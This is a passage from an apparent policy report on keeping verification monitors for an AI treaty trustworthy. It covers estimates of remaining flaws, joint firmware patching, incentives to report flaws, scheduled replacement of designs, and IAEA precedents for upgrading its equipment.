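If the expected number of flaws, μ, is 0.1, growth in the host's abilities hardly matters because there is probably nothing to find. If μ is ten, the device is compromised before it enters service. How long the device can be trusted therefore depends more on how small reviewers can make μ than on how fast the host's abilities grow.

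To be 95% sure that no flaw remains, reviewers need μ, the expected number of remaining flaws, to be about 0.05. If they expect ten flaws at the start, they must find 99.5% of them. If they expect only 0.5, because the device is tiny and carefully built, finding 90% is enough. Each repeated search finds a smaller share of the remaining flaws, because those are the ones that the model tends to miss.

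### The case for exhaustion and the case against

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most confident case that defenders can find every defect in their software. Mozilla searched the code of its Firefox browser in 2026 with Anthropic's models. It argues that attackers have long benefited from the gap between what automated tools could find and what an expert could find with months of effort, and that cheap AI searches close this gap. Mozilla had seen no AI-discovered bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it expects this to continue as long as people can understand the code. It concludes that the number of defects is limited and that defenders are getting close to being able to find them all.

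Some public records support Mozilla. Lbath and colleagues report that vulnerability records issued by software owners for their own products rose by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, compared with 1.6 for those issued by third parties. They suggest that owners have gained most from AI searches so far. An older study of Chromium and Firefox, *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), measured how hard flaws are to find by how often they were rediscovered, and concluded that finding and patching them makes attackers' work harder.

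Mozilla's own numbers are also some of the best evidence against it. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, and one soon afterwards with an early version of Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 more. If all 293 were in the code from the start, the first search found under 8% of them. Mozilla may have searched more widely the second time, and the code changed a little between the two releases, but a treaty reviewer who had stopped after the first search would have badly underestimated how many bugs remained. Weeks after the second search, a researcher still had a complete chain of exploits for Firefox. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the fix for his bug eliminated other teams' Firefox entries from the Pwn2Own hacking contest, so several people had apparently found what Mozilla's search had missed.

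Software in general shows no sign of running out of flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 published vulnerability records from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where a bug's age is known, people reported severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Few records name the tool that found the bug, and outside the Linux kernel only 2 to 3% give the bug's age, so nobody can say how much of the increase is due to AI. One earlier study found no clear sign that mature software runs out of flaws, while another found that flaws declined in OpenBSD after years of audits. Lbath and colleagues call the matter an open question.

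Nearly all of this evidence comes from large programs that keep changing, such as browsers, which have millions of lines of code. The evidence that flaws don't run out applies well to a monitor that runs Linux, uses commercial firmware or contains a popular network library. Reviewers of such a device will remove many flaws and leave an unknown number for the next generation of AI to find. Mozilla can accept that because it can search again with each new model and release a fix within weeks. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of attackers and defenders who both use AI, finds that expected exploits stay finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than discovery and patching. A device that nobody can patch for years fails that condition as soon as the host's efforts grow.

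Mozilla's optimism is much more justified for a small device than for Firefox. A tap that only hashes traffic, with fixed circuits and a few pages of specification, could start with well under one expected flaw. People can read the entire design, and engineers may be able to prove much of it correct. AI review could plausibly make such a device safer than any monitor approved in the past. It would also remove, with little effort, the careless mistakes common in today's embedded products. Contestants at an automotive hacking contest in January 2026 demonstrated 76 unique zero-days in three days (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*). VicOne's *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 2* attributes successful attacks to common weaknesses such as exposed interfaces and debug modes.

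The tap that Cankaya and colleagues propose falls between these cases, since it also re-times packets and rewrites header fields. A reviewer could reasonably set μ low for the hashing circuit and much higher for the rest, then add the two. A code search also misses side channels, so μ should include possible leaks like EUCLEAK. That flaw went unnoticed for 14 years, which is a reason not to set this part of μ close to zero.

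### What an assessor should estimate and report

Arms control has no agreed way to express how long a device can be trusted. Bonin, Uribe and colleagues (2020), in *Facilitating International Cooperation through a Metrics Framework for Comparative Assessment*, argue that negotiators struggle to compare devices because verification has no standard measure like miles per gallon. IAEA safeguards, by contrast, use the probability of detecting a diversion of nuclear material, the probability of a false alarm, and a time limit based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. An exposure estimate could be added to these measures if assessors state where its inputs came from.

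The hardest input to estimate is μ. Reviewers can put deliberate mistakes into copies of the design, and they can also compare the flaws that two teams find. If one team finds *a* flaws, the other finds *b*, and *c* are common to both, a standard estimate of the total is *a* × *b*/*c*. For example, if the teams find eight and six flaws, with four in common, the estimated total is 12. They have found ten different flaws, so about two remain, and the chance that none remains is 14%. The method assumes that the teams search independently, so they should use different models and methods. If both used the same model and the first team found all six of the second team's flaws, the estimate would be eight, with none remaining, and it would be worthless. Llansó and McNeil's *Estimating Software Vulnerability Counts in the Context of Cyber Risk Assessments* offers another check by estimating what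 share of a system's vulnerabilities is still hidden.

Engineers could measure the growth rate for the exposure model on the right kind of device by testing firmware from retired monitors. The IAEA and national laboratories presumably still hold such firmware, from monitors whose designs were frozen long ago. Engineers could search it with a series of AI models from 2024 onwards, spending the same amount on each, and count the exploitable flaws that each new model adds.

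| Quantity to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| Dates of the design freeze and the latest full search | Project records, including the AI model used, the budget and the rule for stopping |
| Expected number of flaws remaining (μ) | Deliberate mistakes found, and overlap between separate teams |
| Rate at which the host could find each one | Results of successive models on the frozen design, adjusted for the host's larger budget |
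| Growth in that rate | The same series, and tests on retired monitors |
| Probability that the device is unbroken at fielding and at retirement | The exposure model, with slow and fast growth |
| Expiry date, when that probability falls below an agreed level | The exposure model |
| Time before the inspecting party would notice an exploit in use | Exercises on installed units |

The expiry date is probably the figure negotiators would find most useful. Suppose they agree on a 90% threshold. Under the simple model, a device with a 5% starting rate expires about two years after the freeze even if that rate stays constant, so it would expire before entering service. With a 0.5% starting rate, a device lasts 21 years after the freeze if the rate is constant, but only 6.1 years if the rate doubles every two years, which leaves little more than a year of service. An assessor who can't tell which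 growth assumption is more accurate should report both dates, and the governments should plan for the earlier one.

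## Patching a device that both sides must trust

Suppose that in a network tap's third year of service, an engineer discovers that the tap leaves packets with a rare kind of header out of its hash. The host may also find the flaw and exploit it if the parties don't fix it, but a fix would put new code into a device that both of them accepted only after years of examination. The host will worry that the new code could leak its secrets, and the inspecting party will worry that it could make forgery easier.

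Haddal and colleagues advise repeating the vulnerability review after any modification. This is sound advice, because a small change can break a protection elsewhere, but it means every repair restarts part of the approval cycle.

How often that happens depends on what the device contains. A small fixed-function tap might need no fix for years, while a Linux-based monitor could need them often. As AI systems report more bugs, the number of publicly catalogued flaws fixed in each release of the Linux kernel has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000, according to TechSpot (2026). A release appears roughly every nine weeks, so if 1% of the fixes affected code that the monitor uses, the parties would have about 120 changes a year to consider. Many would be unimportant, since the kernel's developers catalogue almost any bug that might affect security. But two governments can't hold a joint review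 twice a week, so they would have to collect most fixes into occasional updates and treat only the worst flaws as urgent.

### What the IAEA found when it looked at its own software

In May 2014 the United States and the IAEA held a three-day workshop in Vienna on keeping the software of safeguards instruments usable. *The U.S./IAEA Workshop on Software Sustainability for Safeguards Instrumentation* (Pepper, Pickett and colleagues, 2015) describes software that may need maintenance for more than 20 years, across several generations of hardware. The workshop was mostly about ordinary upkeep, but the problems it covered would also delay an urgent security fix.

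The IAEA had no inventory of its software. The participants agreed unanimously that it should make one, listing each program's version, its owner and the time since its last update. Without such a list, an agency that hears about a flaw in a widely used software library can't tell which of its instruments contain it.

The IAEA often could not see the source code either, because laboratories and companies had mixed their proprietary analysis methods with the rest of a program and then treated all of it as proprietary. The participants suggested putting the proprietary part in a separate module, so that the IAEA could repair the user interface, communications and security functions itself.

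The software also usually came without a warranty requiring the developer to fix mistakes, and developers often moved to other work once an instrument was in service. Some national support programmes considered their contribution complete once they had delivered the software. Small suppliers sometimes depended on a single programmer, so the participants recommended leaving a copy of the source code with a third party.

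The IAEA wanted to make minor changes itself, without spending time and money on a formal request to a member state. Pepper and colleagues warn that it would then have to track and maintain its own versions. In a treaty between rivals, the inspecting party could not make even a minor change alone, because the host would have to examine it. So before the design freeze, the parties should agree on who will hold the source code, who will pay for repairs, and where they will keep spare units and the exact tools that built the firmware.

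### A joint update, step by step

No AI treaty has an agreed procedure for updates. The one described here combines Brotz's comparisons with common practice for commercial firmware.

Patching starts with a report to both parties at the same time, giving the firmware version and an input that triggers the flaw. Either party could abuse this step by sending a stream of doubtful reports that the other has to investigate. The host could also use a genuine report as an excuse to switch the monitor off, so the treaty should require monitoring to continue while the parties prepare a fix.

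Engineers from both sides then try to trigger the flaw on a spare unit kept under joint seal. A party that benefits from the flaw can delay the fix by arguing that the flaw is harmless. The parties can avoid most such arguments by agreeing in advance that any security flaw they can reproduce on the spare needs a fix, even if nobody has shown how to exploit it.

One party writes the fix and the other examines it. The writer might hide a new weakness in the change, and the examiner might keep asking for revisions. Both are harder if the fix is small and the rules forbid unrelated changes.

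A fix is also much easier to check if it only makes the firmware refuse certain inputs that it used to handle. Then, for every input *x*, either new(*x*) = old(*x*) or new(*x*) = refuse, which engineers may be able to prove for a small circuit. For the faulty tap, they could block packets with the rare header instead of trying to hash them correctly. The host might lose a little legitimate traffic, but nothing would leave the building without a hash. The host would also know that the tap's only new kind of output was a refusal.

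Each party then builds the firmware from the agreed source code on its own computers. If the two results have the same hash, neither party altered the firmware during the build. This works only if the parties have removed everything that makes unaltered builds differ, such as the date, folder names and the order in which tools read files. Brotz notes that compiled software can also vary with the compiler and its settings. A party that wants to delay the process can claim that its build doesn't match, so both should keep the intermediate files, which let engineers find where the builds first differ. A matching hash also can't reveal a fault in a tool that both parties used. This is a particular concern for FPGAs because the chip's manufacturer usually supplies the tools without source code.

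Both parties then sign the firmware, and the monitor checks both signatures before accepting it, so a thief with only one party's key can't install anything. However, either party can block a fix by refusing to sign, and if one loses its key, the monitor can never receive another update. The parties need a deadline for signing, and each needs a well-guarded backup of its key.

Representatives of both sides watch the installation. The host can delay it by refusing access, and the inspecting party can use the visit to look around the data centre. The representatives should first copy the old firmware and the logs, because installing the patch may erase evidence that someone has already exploited the flaw.

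Attacks on ordinary network equipment show why they should do this. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Intruders using BRICKSTORM malware stayed in such equipment for nearly 400 days, and the malware routinely survived reboots and standard repairs. Victims that kept logs for only 90 days could not tell how the intruders had got in. A monitor should therefore keep its logs for its whole service life, preferably with a copy outside the host's control. The parties should also give the monitor a new signing key after the fix, because the host may have used the flaw to steal the old one.

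The old firmware still has two valid signatures, so the host could reinstall it after the inspectors leave. To prevent this, the monitor can store a version number that can only go up and refuse any firmware with a lower one. Many chips do this by permanently blowing tiny fuses. If each update uses one fuse, 32 fuses allow 32 updates. Once the fuse is blown, the parties can't go back to the old version if the new one fails, so they could run the new version for a few days first while guards watch the unit.

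Finally, the inspecting party needs proof of what firmware the monitor is running. It sends the monitor a random number, and the monitor returns that number and a hash of its firmware, signed with its private key. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old answer, but a host that has stolen the key can forge a new one. The hash may also cover only the firmware loaded at start-up, in which case it would not reveal an intruder who got in later. Inspectors should therefore remove a few units at random and read their memory chips directly. The host could delay this by claiming that the removal would disrupt its business.

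### How other fields handle urgent fixes

FIPS 140-3 is a standard for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data and protect keys. The certification programme, which NIST runs with Canada, was slow to accommodate urgent fixes. According to Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018), FIPS 140 historically had no process for dealing with vulnerabilities, unlike Common Criteria and the payment-card industry's scheme. After a conference in 2016, manufacturers formed a working group to change this.

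A module's certificate no longer covers it after a patch, because NIST vouches only for the version that a laboratory tested. Even so, NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, updated August 2026) strongly recommends patching first and then having the new version validated by an expedited route.

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* (May 2025) describes that route. A laboratory confirms that the manufacturer changed only what was necessary to correct a published flaw. It tests the requirements that the change affects and runs a fixed set of other tests to check that everything else still works. Once NIST validates the corrected version, the old one normally loses its validation. A larger update can avoid a full validation only if it changes less than 30% of each of several security features, such as the module's services or its self-tests. For example, changing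 two of ten services counts as 20%.

A treaty could adopt much of this, including the rule that the faulty version loses its approval, which would prevent a host from insisting on keeping it. The 30% rule is less suitable, since a single changed line can let a host forge records.

The FIPS queue has shortened. Lawlor (2025), of the testing laboratory Lightship Security, counted 236 modules in process in October 2025 and estimated that about 15 people worked on the whole programme. The aim was to clear the queue by mid-2026. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) shows 244 modules in late July 2026, but NIST's *Modules In Process List* of 30 November shows 181. Only 13 of the modules it names were waiting for a review to begin. Nine of these had waited 33 days or less, and the other four since 2025.

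In two completed cases, most of the time was spent waiting for a review to begin. An Amazon module was on the list for at least 377 days up to June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. It waited 329 of those days, and the review and exchange of comments took the other 48. An Intel module waited 250 of its 341 days, sec-certs reports. Newer submissions still take months. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) announced that SafeLogic had submitted a module on 19 May 2026, and 195 days later the module was still in the comment stage. NIST's list doesn't identify urgent fixes, so none of these figures shows how long the expedited route takes. They do suggest that a treaty body should keep reviewers on call for urgent fixes, because a short review helps little if it starts ten months late.

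The EU's Common Criteria scheme lets a manufacturer have its patching procedure certified together with the product. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2024, the manufacturer can then release a fix for a critical flaw while a laboratory is still re-evaluating it, but must send the laboratory the patch within five working days.

The US Food and Drug Administration generally doesn't require a new approval for a change to a medical device that only improves security. Under its 2016 guidance, a manufacturer doesn't have to formally report a serious flaw if it informs customers within 30 days, distributes a fix within 60, and meets certain other conditions.

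All three fields let people use a fix before the examiners finish, because a hospital or a bank wants its equipment repaired and usually trusts the manufacturer. A treaty host has no reason to trust its rival's unexamined code, and it may prefer to keep the flaw. The European approach is the easiest to adapt. When the governments approve a monitor, they could also approve an emergency procedure that limits what an urgent fix may change and sets the minimum examination required before installation.

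### How quickly attackers use known flaws

The average time between the release of a patch and the first exploitation of the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to figures from Mandiant's parent company reported in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The negative numbers mean that, on average, attackers were using the flaw before the patch came out.

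*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck recorded as newly exploited in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck, Garrity's employer, sells information about exploited flaws. Attackers had used 23% of the 495 on or before the day they entered the public catalogue. That share was 29% in 2025, up from 24% in 2024 according to Garrity's *State of Exploitation 2026*. The median time from entering the catalogue to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026.

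These figures cover only flaws known to have been exploited, and most flaws never are. VulnCheck could confirm exploitation of only 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI, and Garrity concludes that the danger has so far been exaggerated. That conclusion is fair for companies but doesn't reassure a treaty inspector, because criminals can choose among thousands of products, while a cheating host needs a flaw in one particular device.

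A joint update also gives the host a head start, because the host reads the flaw report before anybody has written the patch. Users of ordinary software usually receive a patch at about the time the flaw's details become public. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview can turn known flaws into working exploits, so a host with a similar model might need only days to build one.

American civilian agencies already work to much shorter deadlines than any arms-control body. In June, CISA (2026) ordered them to deal with the riskiest flaws first. They must fix a flaw within three days if it is in an exposed system, attackers are already using it, the attack can be automated and it gives attackers full control (Smith, 2026, *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk*). In these cases they must also check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports.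 The agencies had 180 days to prepare. CISA gave AI's effect on the number of flaws and the time available to fix them as one reason for the order, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*.

### A timetable for one flaw

The following timetable shows how long repairing the faulty tap might take. The normal test run and installation times follow the IAEA's 90-day interval between inspectors' visits. The other figures are illustrative, and the 180 days for government approval is about half the time the Amazon and Intel modules spent on NIST's list.

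| Step | Normal approval (days) | Emergency approval (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Report, and confirmation on a spare unit | 30 | 2 |
| Writing and agreeing the fix | 60 | 5 |
| Building the firmware separately and comparing results | 20 | 2 |
| Vulnerability review | 120 (whole device) | 10 (changed code and everything that depends on it) |
| Test run | 90 | 7 |
| Approval and signature by both governments | 180 | 5 |
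| Installation at every site | 90 | 14 |
| Total | 590 | 45 |

If the host needed two weeks to turn the report into an exploit, it could use the flaw for 576 days under normal approval and for 31 days under emergency approval. Neither period is acceptable unless the inspecting party takes extra precautions, such as sending inspectors to the site or challenging many more of the host's records from that period.

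Emergency approval should expire unless the parties complete the full review and a 90-day test within, say, six months. Otherwise a party could use the emergency route to avoid the full review. The parties should also install the fix at every site as close to the same time as possible, because a host that has learned of the flaw can exploit it on any tap that hasn't been patched.

### What AI can contribute to a fix

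The OpenAI system that built exploits for the Linux kernel also wrote patches. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* quotes the company's view that automated patching is essential for securing software fast enough, but does not report how good the patches were. A better test is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. In its August 2025 final, the teams' automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43 of them.

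The organisers checked that a patch removed the flaw and that the software still worked. A treaty monitor needs a stricter test, because an adversary will study the patch. If a camera mishandles settings files with an overlong name, an AI system might limit the length of the name but leave the same mistake in the code that reads the date. The patched camera would pass a test with the original malicious file, but the host could learn from the patch what sort of mistake to look for.

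People still have to check AI-written fixes, and that has been slow. Garrity's *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) tracked 1,611 AI-discovered findings that had a 90-day disclosure deadline. By 21 July 2026, patches were available for 27 of them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a project with the security company Trail of Bits in which human experts review the AI's findings and help patch them, because many volunteer maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

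If AI cut the writing of the fix from 60 days to 5 and the vulnerability review from 120 to 30, the normal timetable would fall only from 590 days to 445, because government approval, the test run and installation would still take 360. In an emergency, AI would probably help most by searching the rest of the firmware for the same mistake, so that the parties didn't have to repeat the whole procedure a month later. They should use different models to write the fix and to review it.

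### Why a party might keep a flaw secret

A joint update can begin only if somebody reports the flaw. A flaw that leaks data harms the host, so the host wants it fixed, while a hostile inspecting party would rather leave it unfixed. The interests are reversed for a flaw that allows forgery. A flaw that gives complete control of the monitor might be useful to both. The parties can't rely on each other to report flaws, so each has to search for the ones that would harm it.

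Even an honest inspecting party may hesitate, because its report tells the host about the flaw. Suppose that it finds a forgery flaw when the monitor has *T* years of service left, and that the host doesn't know of it but has a constant chance *h* per year of finding it. If the inspecting party says nothing and the flaw stays in place, the expected time for which the host can exploit it is

*T* − (1 − e^(−*hT*))/*h*

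For *T* = 8 and *h* = 5%, this is 1.4 years, or about 513 days. If the inspecting party reports the flaw, at worst the host exploits it from that day until the fix is in place, which is 590 days under normal approval and 45 under emergency approval. With only the normal procedure, the inspecting party would do slightly better to stay silent, and the flaw would never get fixed. The emergency procedure makes reporting clearly better.

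Better AI also strengthens the case for reporting. If the host has a 20% chance of finding the flaw each year, staying silent adds about four years of expected exposure, much more than even the slow repair would. Reporting also tells the inspecting party when the monitor is unreliable, so it can take precautions, an advantage this comparison leaves out. The inspecting party gets no such warning if the host finds the flaw in secret.

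An honest host may also keep quiet about a flaw, because if it reports that its monitor could have produced false records for the past three years, the inspecting party may suspect that the records are false. The treaty should therefore specify that reporting a flaw is not evidence of cheating, and provide a way to recheck the old records, for example against data that the host has kept. A rule requiring each party to report a flaw within a set time of finding it would be hard to enforce, because neither party can prove when the other found it.

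The parties could also pay for regular joint searches for vulnerabilities, with AI models running on computers that both sides watch and the results going to both at once. Neither side could hide what these searches found, but either could still search in private with better models.

### What no update can repair

When a chip starts, the first code it runs is often in read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture. In 2019 a security researcher published checkm8, an exploit for a flaw in this startup code in several generations of iPhones. Apple could correct the flaw only in new chips. In a monitor, the startup code usually checks the signatures on the rest of the firmware, so a host that can exploit a flaw in it may be able to load firmware that neither party has signed.

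Some flaws are in the circuits themselves. If the tap uses an FPGA, engineers can correct mistakes in its circuit by loading a new configuration, but they cannot change the part of the chip that loads and checks the configuration. In 2020 Maik Ender, Amir Moradi and Christof Paar showed that they could decrypt and alter the protected configuration of a widely used family of Xilinx FPGAs, and Xilinx could not patch the chips already in use. The parties can guard units with flaws like these more closely for a time, but they eventually have to replace the hardware.

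Making a device updatable adds risk, because the code that receives and checks updates may contain flaws. Suppose reviewers expect 0.05 flaws in a very small tap and 0.1 in its update code. Adding the update code would lower the chance of a flawless tap from 95% to 86%. The ability to patch is clearly worth the risk for a monitor that runs Linux, where reviewers may expect many flaws. For the smallest taps, the parties might do better to store the firmware in read-only memory on a removable chip. If the firmware ever had to change, engineers from both sides could open the enclosure and swap the chip.

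## Replacing designs and units on a schedule

Some flaws cannot be patched and the host's tools keep improving, so the parties could agree in advance to replace monitors at set times, even if no one has found a fault. They could exchange a unit for another of the same design, choose at random from several approved designs, or introduce a new design. Each option defeats a different kind of attack.

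### Exchanging units of the same design

In a unit exchange, inspectors remove a monitor, install another from the stock kept under joint seal, and take the old one to a laboratory. This defeats attacks on the individual unit, such as wires that the host has attached inside the enclosure or malware in the firmware. It also makes a stolen signing key useless, because the new unit generates its own. But the new unit has the same design flaws as the old one. If the host can take over a network tap with a malformed packet, it can take over the replacement by sending the same packet.

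Exchanges work best against attacks that are risky to repeat. Suppose each physical attack on a tap has a 10% chance of alerting the guards. A host that has to attack again after every yearly exchange has only a 35% chance (0.9^10) of going unnoticed for ten years.

Inspectors should choose units at random and at short notice, because a host that knew the date of an exchange could undo its changes beforehand. If inspectors exchange 5% of the units each month, a single altered unit has a 54% chance of staying in place for a year. If the host has altered ten units, the chance that all of them stay in place is about 0.2%. The host therefore runs a much greater risk if it needs to falsify many monitors than if it needs to falsify only one.

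Replacement suits the optical parts of Cankaya's system particularly well because they have no firmware, where a single flaw could affect every copy. The main worry is that somebody has altered or substituted one of the parts. An inspector can examine the simplest kind of fibre splitter, two strands of glass fused together, under a microscope. If a thorough examination would destroy a part, inspectors would replace it and take the original to a laboratory, as he proposes.

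### Drawing lots among approved designs

Suppose the parties approve three tap designs, with different chips and firmware, and keep units of all three in a jointly guarded store. On installation day they draw lots to decide which design goes into a data centre. To make the draw fair, each side could pick a long random number and give the other side a hash of it. Both would then reveal their numbers, add them together and divide the sum by three, using the remainder to select the design. The last side to reveal might refuse if it disliked the result, so a refusal should let the other side choose.

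This means a host can't plan a secret training run two years ahead and count on facing a tap that it knows how to defeat. If it has an exploit for one of the three designs, it has a one in three chance of receiving that design, and a 4% chance of receiving it three times in a row. The host can see which design has arrived, so it can still cheat when it receives the one it can exploit.

The parties should draw once for the whole data centre, not separately for each link. If the host needs only one broken tap to smuggle data out and the building has four links, separate draws give it an 80% chance of getting the vulnerable design on at least one link. A single draw gives it 33%. (Running several designs on the same link, so that each checks the others, is a different measure.)

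Approving three designs takes more work than approving one, though some of that work may already be done. The IAEA assessed two strong candidates to replace its metal seal and authorized the one it had designed itself, according to its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022—2023* (2022). A treaty body with two strong candidates could consider finishing the approval of both.

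### How many designs must be under approval

Replacing a design removes its flaws, along with any exploits the host has built for them. How much this helps depends on how old the new design is when it enters service.

Suppose that approval takes five years and the parties freeze a new design every two years. Reviewers then always have two or three designs under approval, with an average of 2.5. Each design serves for two years, until its successor is ready, and retires seven years after its freeze. If the discovery rate in the exposure model starts at 5% a year and doubles every two years, a design has a 23% chance of still being unbroken when it retires. If approval took one year, the design would retire three years after its freeze, and the chance would be 77%. Reviewers would have one design under approval about half the time and none the rest of the time.

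Freezing designs more often is a poor substitute for faster approval. If a new design were frozen every year and approval took five years, reviewers would be working on five designs at once. Each design would have only a 51% chance of being unbroken on its first day of service, and a 36% chance when it retired six years after being frozen.

These figures make later designs look more secure than they are, because they are based on the assumption that the host's discovery rate returns to 5% at each freeze. A host that has spent years improving its AI can use that AI on the next design from the first day. If the rate instead doubles every two years regardless of when designs are frozen, a design frozen two years after the first starts at 10% and one frozen four years after the first starts at 20%.

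| Year of design freeze | Starting rate | Unbroken at retirement, five-year approval | Unbroken at retirement, one-year approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 23% | 77% |
| 2 | 10% | 5% | 59% |
| 4 | 20% | 0.3% | 35% |
| 6 | 40% | Almost 0 | 12% |

Replacing designs on a schedule slows the decline but doesn't stop it unless each new design is also harder to break. To hold the chance steady, reviewers would have to make each design half as easy to break as the one before. They would have better AI too, which might be enough for a small device from which they can remove almost every flaw. If they leave many flaws in a large device, replacing it with a design of similar size gains little time.

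### Approving a device in parts

Approval would be faster if the parties didn't have to examine the whole device each time. In modular approval, they spend a long time examining a small core that they expect to keep for many years. In a network tap, the core might be the circuit that computes hashes and the component that holds the signing key. The parties can do a shorter examination when they replace the parts around the core, such as the power supply, the transceivers that turn light into electrical signals, and any processor that manages the tap.

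The treaty text fixes the interfaces between the core and these parts. It specifies the connectors, the permitted voltages, and the format, maximum length and maximum rate of every message. The core rejects anything else, so a new part can't request anything that the old part couldn't. Reviewers still have to test the core against hostile parts. A malicious power supply, for example, could be used for fault injection, so the core needs its own protection.

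The whole tap has about a 73% chance of being unbroken when its outer parts are retired, if the core has a 95% chance of containing no flaw and the outer parts have the 77% chance given by one-year approval. With five-year approval of everything, the chance was 23%. The 73% may be too low, because it counts the tap as broken if any part is broken, and a good core should withstand some of those breaks.

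Cankaya similarly separates the taps, whose logic is fixed, from the software that evaluates their evidence. The inspecting party could add new programs to this software at any time. If the treaty's rules changed, or somebody invented a better test for forbidden training, inspectors could update their checks without replacing any taps. They could also run the new programs on old records, so a cheating host would have to guess what future software might detect.

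Approving a single module can still be slow. One module in the IAEA's camera system lets the agency connect radiation-hardened cameras or the plant operator's own cameras, and detects tampering with the cable. In its *D&IS Programme 2018-2019*, the IAEA planned to have a vulnerability assessment of the tamper detection by June 2018. The assessors finished in 2020, and in January 2022 the IAEA was still waiting for their final report.

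Fixed interfaces can also become outdated. If the treaty text required a particular hash function and researchers broke it, the parties would have to change the treaty as well as the taps. They could instead specify the interfaces in a technical annex that is easier to amend. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows technical changes to its annexes without a formal amendment, provided that its Executive Council recommends them and no member objects within 90 days. In a treaty between two rivals, though, a right to object would let either side block a change. The annex might therefore list a stronger hash function from the start and let either party require the switch.

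### How long it takes to change equipment in the field

An approved design provides no protection until it is installed. The IAEA's replacement of its surveillance cameras is a useful precedent because it took much longer than expected despite careful planning.

The old cameras dated from the mid-1990s. According to ISPO's *Liaisons* (2009), the agency expected to start replacing them in the second half of 2010, at a pace its installation teams could manage. Some old cameras would stay for up to seven years, partly because installers could reach them only when a reactor shut down, and partly because the agency had bought some of them recently and wanted full value from the purchase. By October 2014 it expected to need another four to five years to replace more than 1,200 cameras, as Hadfi reported. According to the 2018–2019 programme, the replacement plan was meeting its goals. Yet the IAEA's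 *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), which covers the year to June 2025, describes the change to the new cameras as "almost completed".

If installers replaced nearly all of the 1,200 between October 2014 and June 2025, they averaged about 110 a year. Replacing the same number every two years would take 600 a year, more than five times that pace. The IAEA wasn't trying to stay ahead of an attacker and could presumably have gone faster with more staff, but its 2018–2019 programme listed shortages of staff and money as the main difficulties for its surveillance work. For 2022–2023, the IAEA had €69.1 million of unfunded safeguards work, up from €45.7 million four years earlier. The pandemic also left a maintenance backlog and forced travelling technicians to spend weeks in quarantine.

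Seals have been slow to change too. The IAEA planned to start replacing its old electronic seal by the end of 2023, and by mid-2025 the new one was in use at eight facilities in four countries. The agency authorized the successor to its metal seal in late 2021 and expected to use both for two or three years, but it was still changing over in mid-2025. It has more than 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, along with over 1,400 cameras.

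The designers let old cameras plug into the new recording equipment so that the change could be gradual. ISPO explains that installers could then replace the server and a few cameras in one visit and leave the rest for later. With a mixed fleet, however, the software has to play recordings from both kinds of camera. *Next Generation Surveillance Review (NGSR)* describes new software that does this, introduced after the previous program had become increasingly difficult to maintain. A mixed fleet is also less secure, because a host with both kinds on its site can attack the weaker one, and the new server needs extra code to accept data from old cameras.

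The IAEA doesn't plan to replace its new cameras until after 2028. Engineers completed the cameras' detailed design in March 2007, so it will be more than 21 years old by then, though the agency updates the firmware. The agency replaces equipment mainly because parts wear out or can no longer be obtained. That is sensible for a civilian agency with a tight budget, but it leads to lifetimes three times as long as the seven years in the example above.

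Replacing monitoring devices might be easier under an AI treaty than at the world's nuclear plants, because a few dozen large data centres would require fewer trips and installers wouldn't have to wait for a reactor to shut down. If a data centre has spare links, installers could replace the taps one link at a time without interrupting its work. The host would still have to certify the new units and escort the rival's technicians on every visit.

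### What replacement would cost

Frequent replacement is affordable only for equipment that is cheap compared with the AI chips. Baker and colleagues warn that states may have to replace AI chips whose security features prove inadequate, whereas engineers could add some kinds of network taps and sensors to chips already in use. If four million chips had to be replaced at $30,000 each, the cost would be $120 billion, and new chips take years to arrive.

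Cankaya expects governments and companies to accept verification only if it costs less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the same four million chips, that is $12 billion or $1.2 billion. If the parties replace every monitor every two years, they buy five sets in a decade, so each set has to cost less than 2% of the hardware's cost to keep the total below 10%. Taps on a data centre's outside links would meet this limit easily, since one set is estimated to cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's cost, but taps on the much heavier traffic inside might not.

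These sums leave out the reviewers, whom the parties would have to employ permanently, and the difficulty of persuading a finance ministry to scrap equipment that works. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and other unattended instruments were available more than 99.9% of the time, but a monitor that the host has secretly broken into could be available just as often.

### New flaws and new chances to obstruct

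Any new design can introduce new mistakes. Laboratory tests of the IAEA's new electronic seal found deficiencies in its hardware and software, and the IAEA had to delay the final corrections to wait for an outside vulnerability assessment. A monitor that has been in service for years has at least already been through this kind of testing and correction.

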